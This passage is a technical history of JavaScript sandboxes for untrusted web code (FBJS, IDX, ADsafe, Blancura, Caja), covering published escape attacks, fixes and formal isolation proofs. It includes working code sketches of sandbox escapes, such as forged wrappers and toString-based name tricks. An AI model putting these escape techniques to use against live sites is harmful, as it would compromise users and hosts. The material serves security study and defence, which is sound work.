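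Facebook responded by changing `ref` so that, in Safari, it also checked whether `this` was an object that `instanceof` could fail to detect. `idx` was unchanged and still converted property names twice. Maffeis and colleagues objected that some browser might supply another object without a prototype, and that guest code might obtain it without using `this`. They also objected that honest programs could not use objects as property names, although a correct check has no reason to forbid this.

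`idx` could also block permitted properties. `({}).toString()` worked in FBJS, but `({})["toString"]()` raised an error. The blacklist was an ordinary object that inherited a `toString` method, so `$blacklist["toString"]` returned a function, which JavaScript treats as true in a condition. Setting that entry to false solves the problem.

### Converting once

The replacement that Maffeis and colleagues propose is called IDX. The rewriter turns `e1[e2]` into

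```
e1[($ = e2,
    { toString: function () {
        return ($ = $String($), CHECK);
    } })]
```

where `CHECK` stands for

```
$BL[$] ? "bad" :
$ == "constructor" ? "bad" :
$ == "eval" ? "bad" :
$ == "Function" ? "bad" :
$[0] == "$" ? "bad" : $
```

Before any guest loads, the host has saved the original string conversion function in `$String` and has filled `$BL` with the blacklisted names. If `e2` is the object from the attack, the access goes like this:

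1. JavaScript evaluates `e2` and stores the resulting object in `$`, without converting it.
2. It creates a new object with a trusted `toString` method, and this object becomes the property name.
3. To carry out the access it has to convert the new object to a string, so it calls the trusted method.
4. The trusted method calls `$String($)`, which runs the guest's `toString` for the only time and gets `"good"`.
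5. It stores that string in `$`, in place of the guest's object.
6. The tests in `CHECK` read the string, and the method returns the same string if it passes.

A string replaces the guest's object before the tests begin, and that string can't change. If the guest's method returns `"caller"` the first time, the blacklist catches it.

The trusted `toString` may look like a detour, since the check could convert `e2` right away. Its purpose is to keep the order of events. In `e1[e2]`, JavaScript evaluates both expressions, then converts the first value to an object if necessary, and only then converts the second to a string. Each of these steps can raise an error or have a side effect, and IDX leaves them in their original order. Maffeis and colleagues also give a shorter version for hosts that don't need this:

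```
($ = e2 + "", ($blacklist[$] ? "bad" : $))
```

Adding an empty string forces the conversion, so `$` holds a string from the start. The result can differ from ordinary JavaScript. For example, string addition calls an object's `valueOf` method before its `toString`, while property access does the opposite. There is no difference for names that are already strings or numbers. The short version is just as secure, so Facebook could have closed the hole in `idx` by changing a few characters.

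The set-up code for the full IDX creates `$BL` without entries that set inherited names to `false`. As printed, it has the same small fault as Facebook's list and would turn `o["toString"]` into `o["bad"]`. This would break some harmless programs but would not let guest code escape.

### The isolation theorem

Maffeis and colleagues proved a two-part theorem about the combination of filters, rewriting and wrappers. First, a guest that has passed the filter and gone through the rewriter never reads or writes a property whose name is on the blacklist, whatever it computes while it runs. Second, if two guests have different prefixes, any global variable that both access is on the implicit list or among the 29 names that the rewriter leaves without a prefix, such as `String` and `parseInt`. Six names, including `Object` and `Array`, are on both lists.

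The blacklist must not contain any of the implicitly accessed names, and the host's set-up code must run first, in an unaltered environment. If a guest ran before it, `$String` might hold a function written by the guest.

The 29 names stay unprefixed because the language gives them a fixed meaning. FBJS did prefix them, so a legitimate call to `toString()` became `a12345_toString()` and failed. The list also seems incomplete. It lacks `Math`, which the same standard defines, so guest code that rounds a number would break unless the host supplied a replacement. As with the short version of IDX, the mistake affects compatibility but not security.

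For the proof, Maffeis and colleagues defined good program states. In a good state, among other things, the variables with dollar names hold the right values, and references to the window, `eval`, `Function` and the original versions of the wrapped methods occur only in permitted places. They showed that the set-up code produces good memory and the rewriter produces a good program. They then showed that a program in a good state has either finished or will reach another good state after one or more steps, without making a forbidden access. They had to check the language's constructs by hand, one group at a time. They called the earlier proofs for Jt and Js "possible, but taxing", and hoped to automate part of the work.

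The theorem is about property names, so it is both broader and narrower than a guarantee for the log. If the host blacklists `log`, a guest can't use a property of that name even on an object it has created itself. If the page also stores the log array under the name `history`, the theorem doesn't cover access through that name unless the host blacklists it too.

The proof also holds only for the language standard. Browsers added features such as `caller` and getters, which are functions that run when a program reads a property, and they differed in how they treated scope objects, as both attacks had shown. Under a literal reading of the standard, creating an object such as `{a: 1}` calls `Object`, which a guest could replace. IDX creates such an object at every access, so the proof departs from that reading and assumes that the language always uses the original `Object`. Maffeis and colleagues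 note that the host could instead save the original under a dollar name and have IDX call that.

Wrappers were vulnerable to another browser difference. In Firefox, `delete Array` restored `Array` with its original methods instead of removing it. Maffeis and colleagues criticize a rival wrapper-based system by Phung, Sands and Chudnov because built-ins could be restored. Their own design does not rename `Array` or ban `delete`, so its wrappers for `sort`, `concat` and `reverse` appear open to the same objection.

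The library is probably the largest gap between the theorem and a real Facebook page. Guests did everything useful through objects such as `a12345_document`, and Maffeis and colleagues left safely wrapping page elements to future work. The two leaks of 2008 that worked in every browser were in library methods of this kind.

### Applications that share built-ins

The second part of the theorem establishes only that the guests' global variables are separate, which is weaker than isolating the applications. It applies to each guest running alone, but on a real page the event handlers of different applications take turns running. It also does not cover properties of objects that the guests share.

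Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly, in *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications*, showed in 2010 what FBJS applications could do with such objects. All objects inherit the same `toString` function, and functions can have properties like any other object. One application could run

```
({}).toString.channel = "message";
```

and another could read the message from the same place. Neither line contains a suspicious name or touches the window. Two cooperating applications gained a channel that Facebook had not provided, and an application could also change the behaviour of another one that knew nothing about it.

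The same weakness led to another escape. Facebook's own code often called functions indirectly, through the methods `bind` and `apply`. An application could put its own `apply` on the shared `bind` function. When the page next received a message from the server, Facebook's code called the replacement and passed it an object that gave access to the window. `ref` and `idx` could not prevent this because the dangerous call was in trusted code, which Facebook did not rewrite. Maffeis and colleagues suggested that Facebook avoid this pattern of calls in its libraries. For a subset of JavaScript close to Js, they proved that guests stay isolated if the host makes all built-in objects and functions read-only.

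### A blacklist applied to the final name

Both `idx` and IDX check the final property name, after any joining and converting, against a blacklist, so an unlisted name passes. FBJS reduced this risk by refusing every name that begins with two underscores, a form browsers often used for their own additions. Facebook had to list `caller` individually because it has no underscores.

Switching to an allowlist would block unlisted names. Maffeis and colleagues call this change to their design "completely straightforward", by which they mean listing the properties of built-in objects that guests may use. They are right about such objects, but the lookup must ignore properties that the list inherits. Otherwise an inherited `constructor` would count as permission, whereas an inherited entry in a blacklist, such as `toString`, causes an unnecessary refusal.

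A list of approved names is harder to apply to the guest's own objects. A game might keep its results in a table and read them with `scores[player]`, where the property names are the players' names, which no host can list in advance. The check would have to permit any name on the guest's own tables but only approved names on built-in objects, so it would need the object as well as the name. `idx` and IDX receive only the name. BrowserShield's `propRead` and `propWrite` also received the object, so they could have distinguished the two cases, but they required a function call for every property access, including the plain `o.x` that FBJS left at full speed.

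Facebook eventually stopped containing applications inside its own page. In March 2011, Facebook's *Platform Updates* announced that developers could no longer create new applications in FBML, the markup language that went with FBJS, and should move to iframes. The stated reason was that developers could then write for Facebook with the same standard tools they used for the rest of the web. A later *Platform Updates* (Ladhani, 2012) reported that the remaining FBML applications would stop working on 6 June 2012, or on 5 July for developers who asked for an extension.

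## ADsafe and its mediating library

Facebook could rewrite its applications because all of them passed through its own servers, but an advertisement may pass through several companies before it reaches the page. A publisher sells space to an advertising network, which may resell it to another network. In September 2009 somebody posing as the telephone company Vonage bought an advertisement on the New York Times site, then changed it so that it took over the window and urged readers to download fake antivirus software. Finifter and colleagues cite this case and argue that rewriting works poorly in such a chain, because a network that receives a rewritten advertisement cannot easily tell whether the previous company rewrote it correctly.

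ADsafe, which Douglas Crockford designed at Yahoo, leaves the guest's code unchanged. A filter called JSLint accepts or rejects the source, and a library of about 1,800 lines, `adsafe.js`, gives accepted code its only access to the page. Crockford (2008) described this in *JSON, ADsafe, and Misty* as "static validation only", with no effect on performance. Every company in the chain can run JSLint on the same source and get the same answer. The project's site, adsafe.org, no longer resolved in 2026, according to wal.sh.

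### What the filter refuses

JSLint began as a tool for improving code quality, and it still rejects programs for bad indentation or an unused variable. The documentation of ADsafe also lists restrictions that matter for security:

- The guest may use no global variables except `ADSAFE` and a few built-ins such as `Array` and `Math`.
- It may not use `this`, `arguments`, `eval` or `with`.
- It may not use property names on a blacklist, which includes `constructor`, `prototype`, `caller` and `valueOf`, or any name that begins or ends with an underscore.
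- It may write `o[e]` only if `e` is a literal or an expression that must produce a number.

Under the last rule, JSLint rejects `a[i]` because `i` might hold a dangerous name, but accepts `a[+i]` because the plus sign converts `i` to a number, and no number turns into a name like `constructor`. For any other computed name, the guest's author has to write `ADSAFE.get(o, name)` instead of `o[name]`, and use `ADSAFE.set` to assign a value. FBJS inserted such checks automatically, whereas ADsafe relies on the author to write them and uses JSLint only to confirm that no unchecked access remains.

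`ADSAFE.get` rejects any name that is neither a string nor a number, so an object cannot convert to one string during the check and another during the access. The library tests this with `typeof`, avoiding the vulnerability that `instanceof` created in FBJS. It then looks up the name in an ordinary object called `banned`. Because `banned` inherits a `toString` method, the lookup also rejects the name `toString`. The same quirk broke harmless programs in Facebook's blacklist, but here it stops guests from using `ADSAFE.set` to install a `toString` method, which the language would call implicitly.

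### Page elements behind reserved fields

A guest hands its program to the library as a function, and the library calls that function with an object named `dom`:

```
ADSAFE.go("GAME_", function (dom) {
  "use strict";
  var line = dom.tag("p");
  line.value("Ten points");
  dom.append(line);
});
```

`GAME_` identifies the part of the page that belongs to this guest. The variable `line` must not hold a real paragraph element, since any element leads to the window. The library therefore returns a wrapper, which ADsafe calls a Bunch. In simplified form:

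```
function Bunch(nodes) { this.__nodes__ = nodes; }

dom.tag = function (kind) {
  if (typeof kind !== "string") { error(); }
  if (allowedTags[kind] !== true) { return; }
  var element = document.createElement(kind);
  return new Bunch([element]);
};
```

The function first checks that `kind` is a string. It then checks it against an allowlist of harmless elements, which omits `script`, and puts the new element in an array in the wrapper's `__nodes__` field. When the guest calls `line.value(...)`, the library gets the element from that field, changes its text and returns nothing that gives the guest access to it.

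JavaScript had no private fields at the time, so any code that held a wrapper could in principle read `__nodes__`. ADsafe hides the field by reserving its name. JSLint rejects `line.__nodes__` because of the underscores, and `ADSAFE.get` rejects the name if guest code builds it at runtime.

The library must also keep elements away from guests in less obvious places. When a user clicks an element, the browser passes the event handler an object that refers to it, so the library must wrap that object before a guest's handler receives it. Methods for moving around the page must stop at the edge of the guest's own part. Style settings need checks because some make the browser load a file. One missing check could let a guest escape, and in *ADsafety*, Politz and colleagues counted about 50 calls to three kinds of assertion, 40 type tests, 5 checks with text patterns and 60 calls to the browser's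 page methods.

A host can also change what guests receive by supplying a function called an interceptor. ADsafe's widget guide gives an example that prevents guests from placing content at a fixed position on the page, where it could imitate the host's content. Interceptors have direct access to the page, so they add to the trusted base on every site that uses them.

### Two methods that leak together

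Taly and colleagues use the log to show why nobody can check such a library one method at a time. With `push` as its only method, the interface is safe under the conditions set out earlier. Suppose the host now adds a method for replacing an entry:

```
var api = {
  push:  function (x)    { log.push(x); },
  store: function (i, x) { log[i] = x; }
};
```

Neither method returns anything, but a guest can still obtain the array:

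```
var stolen;
api.store("push", function () { stolen = this; });
api.push();
```

1. `store` receives the string `"push"` where its author expected a number. It gives the array a property of that name, which takes precedence over the `push` method that all arrays inherit.
2. `api.push()` looks up `log.push`, finds the guest's function and calls it.
3. The call has the form `log.push(...)`, so `this` refers to the array inside the function, and the guest saves it in `stolen`.

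The original `push` is safe because `log.push` can only be the built-in method. `store` makes this untrue without changing the code of `push`. `store` alone gives the guest no reference as long as the host never calls one of the array's methods itself. A reviewer who checked each method separately would therefore approve both.

JSLint's ban on `this` would block the attack as written, but it would not make the interface safe. The built-in array method `forEach` calls a function once per entry and passes it the entry, its position and the whole array. If a guest stored `forEach` under the name `push`, calling `api.push(f)` would pass the log to the guest's function `f`. The fix is to make `store` write `log[+i] = x`, so that a guest could still overwrite entries but could no longer replace a method.

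### One type for everything a guest may hold

A guest can combine calls to a library in unlimited ways, so testing can cover only a few of them. In 2011, two groups published tools that cover all of them at once, and both tried their tools on ADsafe.

Politz and colleagues first had to find out what ADsafe was supposed to guarantee, because it came without a precise statement. They drew up a list from the code and from correspondence with Crockford. If the page adds nothing to the built-in prototypes and all guests pass JSLint, then:

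- guests cannot load new code while they run, or make the library load it for them;
- guests cannot affect the page outside their own part;
- guests cannot obtain direct references to page elements;
- guests on the same page cannot communicate with one another.

They checked these properties with a type system. A type describes a set of values, and a type checker establishes, without running the program, that every operation will receive values of the right type. In *Typed-Based Verification of Web Sandboxes*, Politz, Guha and Krishnamurthi (2014) use the name Untrusted for the type of everything a guest may hold. It includes simple values such as numbers and strings, objects whose ordinary fields contain Untrusted values, and functions that take and return Untrusted values. It excludes page elements. A wrapper contains page elements but still belongs to the type, because its `__nodes__`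 field has its own type that guest code cannot use.

Every library method that a guest can call must then have the type

(Untrusted ∪ Global) × Untrusted × … → Untrusted

The first position stands for `this`, which may be the window (type Global) if a guest calls a copied method without an object, as in the attacks on FBJS. The remaining arguments may be anything a guest can hold, in any number. The result must also be something a guest may hold. This requirement covers arguments the method's author never expected, and it applies to every call, so the order of calls does not matter.

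The method that appends one wrapper's elements to another shows how this works:

```
Bunch.prototype.append = function (child) {
  reject_global(this);
  var elts = child.__nodes__;
  // append the elements
  return this;
};
```

The first line stops the method with an error if `this` is the window. The checker takes such tests into account, so from the second line on it treats `this` as Untrusted and accepts `return this`. Without the test, the method might return the window, and the checker would report a type error.

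The checker also needs types for the browser functions that the library calls. Politz and colleagues wrote about 500 lines of them. They left `eval` without a type, so any use of it in the library is an error. `setTimeout` can take either a function or a string, which it runs as code, so its type permits only functions. The type of `createElement` excludes the string `"script"`.

Checking the library takes about 20 seconds, but Politz and colleagues first had to add 322 annotations. They also copied the test in `reject_global` into 48 methods, because the checker could not follow it into a separate function, and added seven name checks that they did not think were needed for security. The checker could not verify eleven lines, including those of `reject_name`, the function that decides whether a computed name is forbidden. The function is short enough to inspect by eye, but much of the library's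 safety depends on it.

The main theorem states that if every expression in the guest has the type Untrusted and the library passes the checker, every expression in the guest still has that type after each step of execution. A guest therefore never holds a page element, and neither the guest nor the library can load new code. Politz and colleagues could not prove that guests stay within their own part of the page, partly because this depends on JSLint's checks of HTML. The claim about communication was false.

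The theorem applies to real guests only if everything JSLint accepts has the type Untrusted. Politz and colleagues tested this on ADsafe's sample programs and on programs that should fail, but did not prove it. A host would not need this assumption if it ran the type checker on guests instead of JSLint, and it could also accept more programs.

### Tracing references with ENCAP

Taly and colleagues built a tool called ENCAP, which uses a points-to analysis to work out which objects each variable might refer to. It gives a label to every place in the source that creates an object, and treats all objects created there as one. It then derives facts by rules such as

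Stack(x, l) :− Stack(y, l), Assign(x, y)

Under this rule, if `y` may refer to an object labelled l and the program assigns `y` to `x`, then `x` may refer to that object too. Other rules cover properties, prototypes, function calls and the implicit calls to `toString` and `valueOf`. The tool applies the rules until they yield nothing new, which must happen eventually because the program has finitely many labels and names.

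The guest's code is not available in advance, so Taly and colleagues represent all possible guests by one set of facts. These facts describe an imaginary guest that reads every property it can reach, stores every value it holds wherever it can, and calls every function with every combination of arguments. If the analysis finds no way for this guest's test variable, `un`, to refer to a protected object, no real guest can obtain a direct reference to one.

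With `store` in the log's interface, the analysis reaches the leak in three steps:

1. The guest may call `store` with one of its own functions, so any property of the array, including `push`, may refer to that function.
2. `api.push` calls `log.push`, so it may call the guest's function with the array as `this`.
3. The guest may copy `this` to `un`, so `un` may refer to the log.

Without `store`, the first step is impossible and the others do not follow.

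ENCAP ignores the order of statements and merges all calls to the same function. This lets a finite computation cover every sequence of calls, but it also causes false alarms. Taly and colleagues got many of them when they ran ENCAP on a library from Google's Caja. The library's methods all passed their results through one function, `freeze`, and the analysis treated each call to `freeze` as if it might return the result of any other.

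The analysis was precise enough to be useful on ADsafe once Taly and colleagues had marked which property accesses used only numbers or permitted names. Analyzing the library, which they put at about 1,700 lines, took 5 minutes and 27 seconds on an ordinary workstation. The tool reported that guests could obtain the page's document through the methods `lib` and `go`. Taly and colleagues used this report to build an attack that worked in Firefox, Chrome and Safari. After they repaired the library, the tool reported no leaks.

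### Forged wrappers and unchecked values

The fault was in `lib`, which lets a guest register a set of functions under a name of its choice:

```
function (name, f) { adsafe_lib[name] = f(adsafe_lib); }
```

`lib` did not check the name, so a guest could choose `__nodes__`. This gave the shared object `adsafe_lib` the field that the library expects in a wrapper, filled with fake elements made by the guest. `go` gives guests access to `adsafe_lib`, so the guest could copy the `value` method from a genuine wrapper onto it and call it there. The method treated the fake element as real and passed a real node of the page to its `appendChild` function, which belonged to the guest. Taly and colleagues repaired `lib` by making it reject reserved names, and Yahoo adopted the change immediately.

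Politz and colleagues found another way to forge a wrapper, this time through the filter. JSLint rejected `__nodes__` after a dot but accepted it in quotation marks:

```
{ "__nodes__": [fakeNode] }
```

They found the error because JSLint accepted this program even though it did not fit the type Untrusted. Crockford fixed JSLint. He had promised a plate of shrimp to anyone who got a malicious program past it, and he bought two of the researchers all seven shrimp dishes on a restaurant's menu.

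Both attacks worked because the library treats any object with a `__nodes__` field as a wrapper it created. ADsafe therefore had to prevent guests from creating this reserved field on any object, as well as from reading it. It had to enforce the ban on creating it separately in the filter, in `ADSAFE.set` and in each library method that writes to a computed name.

Another bug concerned styles. The library searched each new style value for the text `url`, so that guests could not make the browser load outside files:

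```
if (/url/i.test(value)) { error(); }
```

The library did not check that `value` was a string, so a guest could supply an object that changed between the test and its use, as with property names in FBJS. In Firefox, one style setting could load a file containing scripts, so the attacker could run code that JSLint had not checked. The published attack also put the name `toString` in quotation marks, so the filter's mistake with quoted names probably helped the attack too. Crockford added a function that rejects anything except a string, and 18 of the library's functions now call it.

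The method `getStyle` had a simpler flaw. It returned `sty[name]` without checking the name, so a guest that passed `__proto__` as the name received the prototype shared by all such style objects on the page. The guest could then replace the prototype's methods and interfere with the host or other guests. Crockford fixed this by adding the same name check that `ADSAFE.get` uses.

Even after this repair, guests could communicate through shared built-ins, as in FBJS. Crockford pointed out that one guest can leave a message in a property of the `concat` function that all arrays inherit, and he withdrew his claim that guests could not communicate. The type system allows this because a guest may hold both the function and the message.

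Politz and colleagues also ran their checker on older versions of the library, and it reported type errors for bugs that others had already found. These included the fault in `lib`, a method that returned `this` when it might be the window, and the function for creating elements, which converted its argument twice.

### What each verification takes for granted

The two tools start from different descriptions of the language and the filter. Taly and colleagues assume that guests run in SES-light, a restricted form of JavaScript with read-only built-ins. The message on `concat` is impossible there because guests cannot add properties to that function. A method that returns `this` is also less dangerous, because a copy called without an object would return `undefined` instead of the window. Both problems existed in browsers of the time, but an analysis of SES-light would not reveal them.

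ENCAP also assumes that the filter keeps guests from naming reserved fields, so it could not have found JSLint's error with quoted names. In the style attack, the browser loads a new program and no protected reference passes to the guest, so ENCAP's proof about references does not cover it.

Politz and colleagues could find these bugs because they modelled the older, more permissive JavaScript and compared their model of the filter with JSLint itself. However, their checker protects kinds of objects, while ENCAP can protect a particular object. The log contains only values from guests, so it would fit the type Untrusted, and a library method that returned it would pass the type checker. To prevent this, the host would have to give the log a special type. With ENCAP, it is enough to mark where the program creates the array.

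Both methods rely on a description of the browser. Taly and colleagues use a crude but cautious one, in which every method of every page object returns the document. Politz and colleagues wrote a more precise one in 500 lines of types, but their proof holds only if those types are correct. If they had overlooked that a browser function can run a string as code, the library could have passed a string to that function and still been verified.

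Neither proof establishes that a real page starts in the state the proof assumes, either. Some array methods in older versions of Firefox could return the window, so ADsafe replaces them when it loads. The type checker verifies that the replacements are safe, but not that the library actually installs them. Politz and colleagues suggest checking this by loading the library in a browser. Taly and colleagues wrote a set-up script that imitates SES-light in an ordinary browser, but had no proof that the imitation was correct.

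### Methods that the host page adds

According to ADsafe's documentation, guest code will be safe on a web page provided that the page adds no dangerous methods to the built-in prototypes. Politz and colleagues assume a stricter version of this requirement in their definition of safety. Finifter and colleagues measured how many popular sites would have met it.

Researchers modified WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari and Chrome at the time, to record every reference from one JavaScript object to another. Before each page loaded, they ran a guest that created nearly every kind of built-in object ADsafe permits, and marked everything the guest could reach as vetted. They then loaded the page and recorded each new object the page attached to a vetted one. Finally, they read the source of the exposed functions and tried to write a guest that used one of them to escape.

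The sample, from May 2009, was 90 of the 100 most visited sites in the United States, without the adult sites and one duplicate. Of these, 53 (59 percent) exposed at least one new property to guests. Finifter and colleagues could write a working escape for 33 (37 percent). They stopped at the first escape for each site and may have missed others, so 37 percent is a lower bound. All but one of the sites that exposed 20 or more properties were exploitable. The New York Times exposed 61 properties, four months before the false Vonage advertisement.

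The method that people.com added to all strings looks entirely innocent. It returns the last `n` characters of a string, or the whole string if it is too short:

```
String.prototype.right = function (n) {
  if (n <= 0) { return ""; }
  if (n > String(this).length) { return this; }
  // otherwise return the last n characters
};
```

JSLint forbids guests to use `this`, but the `right` method is part of the host's code, where the rule does not apply. A guest could copy the method to a variable and call it with a large number, and it would return the window. No blacklist contained the name `right`. Twitter used the popular library Prototype, which gave every string an `evalScripts` method. This method ran any scripts it found in the string, so it gave guests the equivalent of `eval`.

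Publishers could remove such methods, but Finifter and colleagues doubted that they would, since a publisher can choose an advertising network that does not require this. Even if a publisher cleaned up a page, developers would probably reintroduce the same idioms as they changed it.

They proposed to replace the blacklist with an allowlist based on prefixes, in a version of ADsafe called Blancura. Each guest has to put its own prefix on every property name, so that `obj.foo` becomes

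```
obj.BLANCURA_GUEST1_foo
```

The host's `right` method has no such prefix, and the guest cannot name it. Useful built-in methods would be out of reach as well, so the library gives the approved ones a second name before the guest starts:

```
String.prototype.BLANCURA_GUEST1_indexOf =
  String.prototype.indexOf;
```

This also solves the problem that arose with FBJS of applying an allowlist to the guest's own tables. Any name with the right prefix is acceptable, so the check needs only the name, not the object.

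Finifter and colleagues turned JSLint's filter into one for Blancura with a 43-line patch. They also wrote a compiler that adds the prefixes to existing ADsafe programs. The compiler leaves a program that already has them unchanged, so any network in the chain can verify an advertisement by running the compiler and comparing its output with its input. The longer property names do not measurably affect speed, because the browser turns them into numbers when it reads the program.

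The prefixes do not cover implicit calls. If a host replaces `toString` or `valueOf` with a method that a guest can exploit, the guest can trigger it without naming it. Facebook was the only site in the sample that had replaced either method, and its version was harmless. Blancura also allows loops over all of an object's property names. A guest can use such a loop to read the names that the host has added to a prototype and to identify other guests on the page by their prefixes.

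## Caja, Secure ECMAScript and object capabilities

FBJS, ADsafe and Blancura control which property names a guest can use. But a name is dangerous only because of the object it leads to, and the page may expose the same object under another name. Google's Caja (Spanish for "box") instead controls which objects a guest can reach. *Caja* (Miller, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) presents it as a subset of JavaScript in which every reference is an object capability.

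According to *Google Caja*, a short history by one of the developers, the project began when Mark Miller joined Google. Miller had already designed the capability language E, and a colleague, Mike Samuel, had a prototype for adding extensions to Google Calendar. Google later used Caja to run customers' scripts in its Apps Script service. Yahoo adopted Caja in December 2008 for gadgets in My Yahoo and Yahoo Mail, which brought it 275 million users, according to Willison (2008).

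### What a guest may hold

Under the object-capability rule, code can affect the world outside itself only through references that it holds. It can come to hold a reference in three ways:

- The host supplied the reference when the code started.
- The code created the object itself.
- Other code that already held the reference passed it on.

Code can pass on a reference only if it can reach both the object and the recipient. Two guests that start with no shared objects therefore stay unconnected unless the host introduces them. Creating an object doesn't get around this, because a new object starts only with references that its creator could give it.

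JavaScript already meets one precondition for object capabilities because it is memory-safe, so a program cannot forge a reference from a number, which a C program can do. But it breaks the rule that code can use only what it has been given, because code can reach many things by default, including the window, `eval` and built-ins that any program can change.

Miller, in *Remaining Hazards and Mitigating Patterns for Secure Mashups in EcmaScript 5*, illustrates the rule with a counter:

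```
function makeCounter() {
  var count = 0;
  return {
    incr: function () { return ++count; },
    decr: function () { return --count; }
  };
}
```

Only the two inner functions can use the variable `count`. If the host gives one guest the whole counter and another guest just `counter.decr`, the second guest can count down and see the result but cannot count up. The host doesn't need a list of forbidden names or a record of what each guest may do.

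However, the first guest can assign its own function to `counter.decr`, and anyone who later calls that method, including the host, will run the guest's code. The counter is safe to share only if the host freezes it, so that nobody can change, add or delete its properties. JavaScript in 2008 had no way to freeze an object, so Caja had to simulate freezing.

### How Caja translated a property read

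Caja's translator, which the developers called the cajoler, was a Java program that processed the guest's source before it reached the browser. It rejected `with`, `eval` and every name ending in two underscores, and rewrote most of the rest. Take a guest that uses the log's interface:

```
api.push("Ten points");
var t = api.title;
```

In simplified form, the output is:

```
___.loadModule(function (___, IMPORTS___) {
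  var api = ___.readPub(IMPORTS___, "api");
  ___.callPub(api, "push", ["Ten points"]);
  var t = ___.readPub(api, "title");
});
```

The object `___` is Caja's run-time library. `IMPORTS___` holds whatever the host gives the guest, and the translator turns each undeclared variable in the guest's code into a property of `IMPORTS___`. If the guest refers to `window`, it therefore gets the import of that name, or `undefined` if there is none. Two guests can exchange messages only if the host puts the same mutable object in both guests' imports.

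The remaining danger is in the dots. Every read of a property becomes a call to `readPub`, whose behaviour Miller and colleagues specify roughly as follows:

```
function readPub(obj, name) {
  return canReadPub(obj, name) ? obj[name] : undefined;
}
function canReadPub(obj, name) {
  if (endsWith(name, "_")) { return false; }
  if (obj[name + "_canRead___"]) { return true; }
  if (!isRecordOrArray(obj)) { return false; }
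  if (!hasOwnProperty(obj, name)) { return false; }
  obj[name + "_canRead___"] = true;
  return true;
}
```

The permission to read `title` is a property of the same object, named `title_canRead___`. Similar flags record whether guests may call, set, delete or list a property. Guests cannot see or forge these flags, because the translator rejects such names in the source and the first test rejects them when a guest computes them.

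A guest may read any own property of a plain record or array, and the function sets a flag to speed up the next check. On any other object, the guest may read only properties that trusted code has flagged. Objects inherit flags like other properties, so one flag on a prototype lets the guest read that property on every object that inherits from it.

This solves the problem that made a simple allowlist unworkable in FBJS. A game can look up `scores[player]` even when the player's name is not on the allowlist, while looking up that name on a built-in object returns `undefined`.

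As printed, though, these functions have a flaw that FBJS also had. They do not convert a computed name to a string before checking it, so an object whose `toString` result changes between calls could pass the check under one name and then give access to a different property. A safe implementation has to convert the name once, before the check, and use that string for both steps.

Writes go through `setPub`, which refuses to change a frozen object. To freeze an object, the library marks it as frozen and sets its write and delete flags to false. The browser does not check these flags, so the restriction applies only to rewritten code. Caja froze all guests' functions this way, along with nearly everything in the default environment, so guests could not pass messages through the shared `toString` function as FBJS applications could.

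Caja had separate rules for the keyword `this`. Objects could have private fields, whose names ended in one underscore and which code could access only through `this`. If an object stored a function supplied by a guest and later called it as a method, `this` would give the guest access to the object's private fields. The translator therefore allowed functions that mention `this` to appear only in a few positions, such as the definition of a class. A guest that read a method as a value got a wrapper tied to the original object, and the wrapper would not run on any other object. In FBJS and ADsafe, guests had obtained the `window` object by copying a method to a variable and calling it through that variable.

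Miller and colleagues wanted translated programs to either behave as before or fail visibly, but they list several exceptions. For example, two objects of the same class normally share one `getX` function, but under Caja, comparing their `getX` methods gives false because each has its own wrapper.

### Taming built-ins and page elements

Guests also need some objects that were not written in Caja. Taming makes such an object safe to give to a guest, either by marking its harmless parts or by wrapping it. Miller and colleagues give an allowlist for the built-ins. It omits `eval` and `Function`, includes most of `Math`, and has versions of mutating array methods, such as `push` and `sort`, that do not modify frozen arrays.

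The tables allow two exceptions for convenience, `Date` and `Math.random`. A guest can get the time from `Date`, which can help it read a timing channel. `Math.random` draws on hidden state that changes with each call, so a poor implementation could let one guest infer how often another had used it. Miller and colleagues recommended that browsers supply better random numbers.

Caja wraps page elements, as ADsafe does. Van Acker and Sabelfeld describe how the host first tames the window and passes only the result to the guest, so the guest can use the page only through wrappers. Miller and colleagues compare these wrappers to device drivers in an operating system. Caja protects the wrapper from the guest, but the wrapper is ordinary JavaScript with full access to the page, and nothing protects the page from mistakes in the wrapper. Miller and colleagues advise hosts to write as little of this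 code as possible.

According to Caja (2009), an advisory from the project, an attacker could construct a fake page-element wrapper and possibly trick Caja into handing over powerful objects. Felix Lee of Yahoo found a way to turn this into a complete escape in Internet Explorer 6 and 7, and the developers' first repair did not close the hole. The library had constructors that only it was meant to use, for making wrappers. Forged wrappers in ADsafe had exploited the same confusion between objects the library made and objects that only looked like them.

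### Capability safety and authority safety

Miller and colleagues stated Caja's guarantees without proving them. In 2010, Maffeis and colleagues set out to prove that Caja's core obeys the object-capability rule and that following the rule is enough to isolate guests. They found that isolation requires only part of the rule, which they called authority safety.

In their definition, a program's authority is an upper bound on everything it may read or write, starting from a given state of memory. Suppose that guest t runs and changes the memory from H to K, and that guest u runs later. A language is authority safe if two conditions hold for all such guests:

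- "Only connectivity begets connectivity." If t writes nothing that u has authority to read, then auth(K, u) = auth(H, u).
- "No authority amplification." If t does write something of that kind, then auth(K, u) ⊆ auth(H, u) ∪ auth(H, t) ∪ N, where N stands for reading and writing the things that are new in K.

If guests t and u share a linked list, for instance, t can give u access to an object by adding it to the list. But u cannot gain access to anything that t did not have or create.

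These conditions allow a host to check isolation before it runs any guest. The host must verify that no guest's initial authority includes a forbidden action, and that no guest has authority to write something that a later guest has authority to read. Maffeis and colleagues proved that the guests then remain isolated whatever code they run.

Capability safety is stronger than authority safety. A program's authority must come entirely from the references it contains, and each reference must give no more authority than the objects reachable through it. Maffeis and colleagues proved that every capability-safe language is also authority safe. The reverse seems not to hold. Their own JavaScript subset, which lets guests use `this` and some global variables, is authority safe. But what a global name gives a guest depends on the contents of memory at that moment, and they saw no useful way to assign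 fixed capabilities to such a program.

They proved capability safety for Core-Cajita, a small language based on Cajita, the part of Caja without `this`, which the developers recommended for new programs. In Core-Cajita, a guest is a function that receives all its outside variables as arguments and can read and write properties only through the functions `getPub` and `setPub`. The theorem assumes that `getPub` returns either the true value of a property or nothing, and that a successful `setPub` changes only that property. It also assumes that `getPub` never returns `eval`, `Function`, any of the four methods that could return the window, or a built-in such as `push` that may change the object it runs on.

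The proof does not cover several parts of the real system. Maffeis and colleagues had no formal specification of Cajita, so they inferred its details from the published code, and they say their result concerns the design, not the implementation. The theorem excludes the original `push` and `sort` methods and does not examine the modified versions that Caja gave guests. The proof also leaves out the translation of existing programs, which by then used a separate language, Valija, that Caja compiled to Cajita. It does not cover the page-element wrappers, where the 2009 escape occurred. It assumes that guests run one after another, but on a real page their event handlers interleave.

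### Review, running cost and archiving

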